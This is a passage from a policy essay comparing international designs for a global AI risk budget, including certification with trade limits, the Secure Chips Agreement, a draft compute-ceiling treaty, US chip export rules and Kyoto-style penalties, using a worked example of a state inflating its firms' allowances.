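The last step, which Trager and colleagues treat as optional, is a clever way to get governments to enforce penalties. International penalties usually fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Here State B would lose its own certificate if it kept trading with an uncertified State A, so enforcement would be the default. But a treaty with this clause would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, other states might drop the clause or the treaty might collapse.

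National regulators would also keep foreign inspectors away from most commercial secrets, which matters to states with leading developers. States that lack expertise could ask the organisation to monitor their firms.

The proposal contains no risk quotas, so a global budget would have to add a standard requiring each certified state to keep its firms within its national total. If State A gave A1 300 and let its firms' total reach 550, it would lose its certificate. A1 could then no longer sell in States B and C, and State A could no longer buy their chips. In the earlier example with rivalry, State A gained 15 by inflating alone. Trade losses above 15 would outweigh that gain if discovery were certain, but they would have to exceed 45 if the organisation caught only one case in three.

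A total trade ban over a 10 percent excess might look so disproportionate that nobody would impose it. Trager and colleagues use the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, as one of their models. It judges states on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and puts weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list. A similar scale for AI could start with extra inspections and end with a trade ban.

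Some of the material for such grades exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of states' AI rules, gives a state a B for having policies specific to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The top grade also requires permissions, human oversight, traceable behaviour and regulatory action. For cross-border enforcement, the index checks, for example, whether a state has signed a cooperation agreement on AI with another country. It relies on public searches, which can show whether State A has a regulator but not whether that regulator halved A1's risk estimate.

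Belfield builds on the same idea with a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states with a certified system of AI regulation could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. He thinks the agreement would need the active participation of just five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them wouldn't relieve the pressure on a state for long, and a state that set itself up as a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, would soon fall behind.

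Belfield expects the certifying agency to consist at first of American allies, without China. China and the United States have the most reason to inflate, but China would be outside the system, and the United States, as one of the five producers, would control much of what the system could withhold.

### A uniform ceiling that gives out no quotas

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets limits on training instead of dividing a risk budget. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and any further training of existing models above 10^23. States enforce these limits on their own firms, and other states check that they do.

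The checks are intrusive. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

State A has no quota to inflate under this treaty, but A1 can still increase its total risk by adding runs. If each run at the ceiling carries 50 units of risk, a sixth run raises A1's total from 250 to 300. A rival's inspector could refuse the sixth run, but inspectors who did this regularly would in effect be assigning quotas case by case.

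Scher and colleagues would reply that they set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so the number of runs shouldn't matter. That holds only if algorithms don't improve, and Barnett cites estimates that they become three to sixty times more efficient each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and proposes interviewing researchers to check compliance. A risk budget would not need these measures if assessors could measure risk directly.

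A government could still seek favourable treatment for its developers through the exemptions. The treaty's technical body may allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, and State A could claim that A1's next model serves one of these purposes. The United States and China, the first members of the governing council, could each veto the exemption.

The same vetoes weaken enforcement. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, so either of the two could block one at its own site. Neither could easily block all scrutiny, because both would run their own intelligence operations and the treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers. The council can order a violator to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, but only by consensus. The draft also lets any member act alone against dangerous development, with cyberattacks or military strikes as a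 last resort. Such attacks between two nuclear powers would be enormously risky, and they would be an absurd response to an excess of 50 units.

The table shows the immediate result of State A's attempt under each design if assessors measure current risk correctly and reviewers notice an excessive plan.

| Design | A1 | State A | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 300 | 550 | 1,050 |
| Fixed national totals | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
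| National plans with a central veto | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Benchmarks, with A1's past compute overstated | 286 | 524 | 1,000 |
| Fixed totals and a ceiling of 250 per firm | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Certification, before trade limits take effect | 300 | 550 | 1,050 |
| Uniform ceiling, with a sixth run | 300 | 550 | 1,050 |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest AI precedent for combining national and company limits came from one government acting alone. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls sensitive exports, announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced closed models.

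BIS counted chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

The rule put countries into three groups. BIS would normally approve licences for a short list of close allies, and normally refuse them for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Each remaining country had an allocation, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double this by making certain commitments to the American government. The allocation covered 2025 to 2027, and BIS would normally refuse licences once a country had used it up, according to the National Law Review.

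Companies could also get their own authorisations, of two kinds:

| | Universal authorisation | National authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in the United States or a listed ally | Companies based anywhere except embargoed countries and Macau |
| Where they could build | Anywhere except embargoed countries and Macau | In the country the authorisation covered |
| Main limit | At most 25% of their computing power outside the listed countries, and less than 7% in any one country there | Up to about 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, counted separately for each company and country |

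The percentages and the figure of 320,000 come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that American companies also had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore put up to 250,000 outside the listed countries, with up to just under 70,000 in any one unlisted country, which is more than that country's basic allocation.

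None of these chips counted against the host country's limit. In an example from BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the chips that a company called ABC buys under ordinary licences use up the country's allocation. Once ABC has a national authorisation, it gets its own allocation and stops using the country's. A country with two such companies could receive 640,000 chips through them and still have its basic limit of 50,000 for everyone else, for a total of almost fourteen times that limit.

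A risk budget that copied this feature would exceed its limit. If the global body gave A1 250 allowances directly and left State A with 500 for its other firms, the world's total would rise from 1,000 to 1,250. To stay within the limit, the body would have to subtract A1's 250 from State A's share before handing over the rest.

This was a reasonable choice for BIS, which cared more about keeping advanced chips secure than about limiting their number. Authorised companies had to meet strict requirements on cybersecurity, staff and supply chains. A risk budget, however, is meant to limit total risk, and even a well-run developer uses up part of that total.

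The rule had one advantage over Europe's national plans: host governments could not inflate their allocations, because American officials issued the licences. But those officials set no limit on their own country, and they required American companies to keep most of their computing power at home or with listed allies. A state that controls the supply of chips can prevent inflation elsewhere while leaving its own developers unlimited.

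The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how well the limits would have worked. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that BIS promised a replacement without saying when it would come or what it would contain.

The replacement was introduced piecemeal and uses licences instead of national totals. In January 2026, BIS moved some chip exports to China from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. The change was narrow. BIS would still normally refuse shipments to China from third countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, including for chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth (Federal Register, 2026).

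The larger change took effect on 19 November 2026. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, describes it as an attempt to stop China from using American technology through overseas data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists two main changes for such data centres:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country.
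- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, as well as to the groups of countries that needed one before the Diffusion Rule. For the five newly added countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

A Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence for its chips, while a qualifying American company building one there does not. The rules no longer set national totals, but they still give favoured companies an easier route. The risks of smuggling and espionage may justify some of the difference. But a government that wants its own firms to lead would also be likely to favour them in this way, so other states would have reason to worry if a single government ran a global budget.

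### Making a state pay for its excess

Any of these designs could penalize a state that issues too many allowances by taking some away later. The Kyoto Protocol's rules multiplied a state's excess emissions by 1.3 and subtracted the result from its assigned amount for the next period. Under the same rule, if State A exceeded its 500 units by 50, it would lose 65 the following year and have 435. Its firms would impose 985 units over the two years, slightly less than the 1,000 they would have imposed if State A had obeyed.

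Kyoto's penalty had two weaknesses. Governments wrote it before agreeing on the next period's targets, so a state could bargain for a looser target to make up for the deduction. A risk budget should therefore fix several years' totals at once. A state could also leave the protocol, as Canada did. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it left. They concede that this would be hard to enforce, and point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

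The multiplier also has to allow for excess that nobody discovers. If the chance of discovery is q and the penalty multiplies the excess by m, inflating costs State A more than it gains when

m × q × (value of an allowance next year) > value of an allowance this year

If allowances are worth the same in both years and inspectors catch one case in four, m must exceed 4, so State A would lose more than 200 allowances for an excess of 50. If State A values an allowance twice as highly this year as next, m must exceed 8, and the penalty would take more than 400 of its 500 allowances.

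No multiplier will deter a government that expects to win the AI race this year, but shorter periods would help. The global body could release State A's allowances in quarterly batches of 125. If inspectors found an excess of 50 in March, a deduction of 65 would leave State A with 60 for the next quarter, affecting A1 while the race was still on.

The treaty should also specify which firm loses allowances. Otherwise State A could keep A1 at 250 and take all 65 from A2 and A3, which gained nothing from the excess. Deducting the 65 from the firm that received the extra allowances would cut A1 to 185 over the following year.

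Honest mistakes should be treated more leniently. If a later audit raises the estimate of A1's risk from 250 to 300, the body could deduct 50 without a surcharge and apply the multiplier only if State A hid evidence or issued allowances it didn't have. A full surcharge for every upward revision would give governments a strong reason to resist new evidence about their developers.

### The designs compared

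Several of these designs work better together. A single registry could hold fixed national totals, apply a ceiling to each firm and make quarterly deductions, while governments still decided how to divide allowances below the ceiling. State A could still understate A1's risk, however, unless the global body chose the assessors or could reject their estimates.

| Design | Who can inflate | Who can detect it | Who enforces | What it needs from states |
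|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed national totals | A host state that understates its firms' risk | Foreign assessors; domestic rivals if one firm gains at their expense | The registry for totals, host states for firms | Agreement on every share in advance |
| National plans with a central veto | A host state whose estimates reviewers cannot check | The global body's reviewers | The global body, by withholding approval | Acceptance that firms may have to wait during disputes |
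| Common benchmarks | A host state that overstates its firms' past compute | Other states, which lose allowances | The global body for totals, host states for firms | Open compute records and one formula |
| Ceiling on each firm | A host state that splits a firm on paper or understates its risk | Auditors who trace ownership and funding | The registry and host states | Ownership records and a limit on their champions |
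| Certification with trade limits | A host state with a lenient regulator | The certifying organisation | Other states, through trade rules | Laws against trade with uncertified states |
| Uniform ceiling | No state, since there are no quotas, but states can hide runs or seek exemptions | Rival inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Host states first, then other members | Foreign inspectors on site and limits on research |
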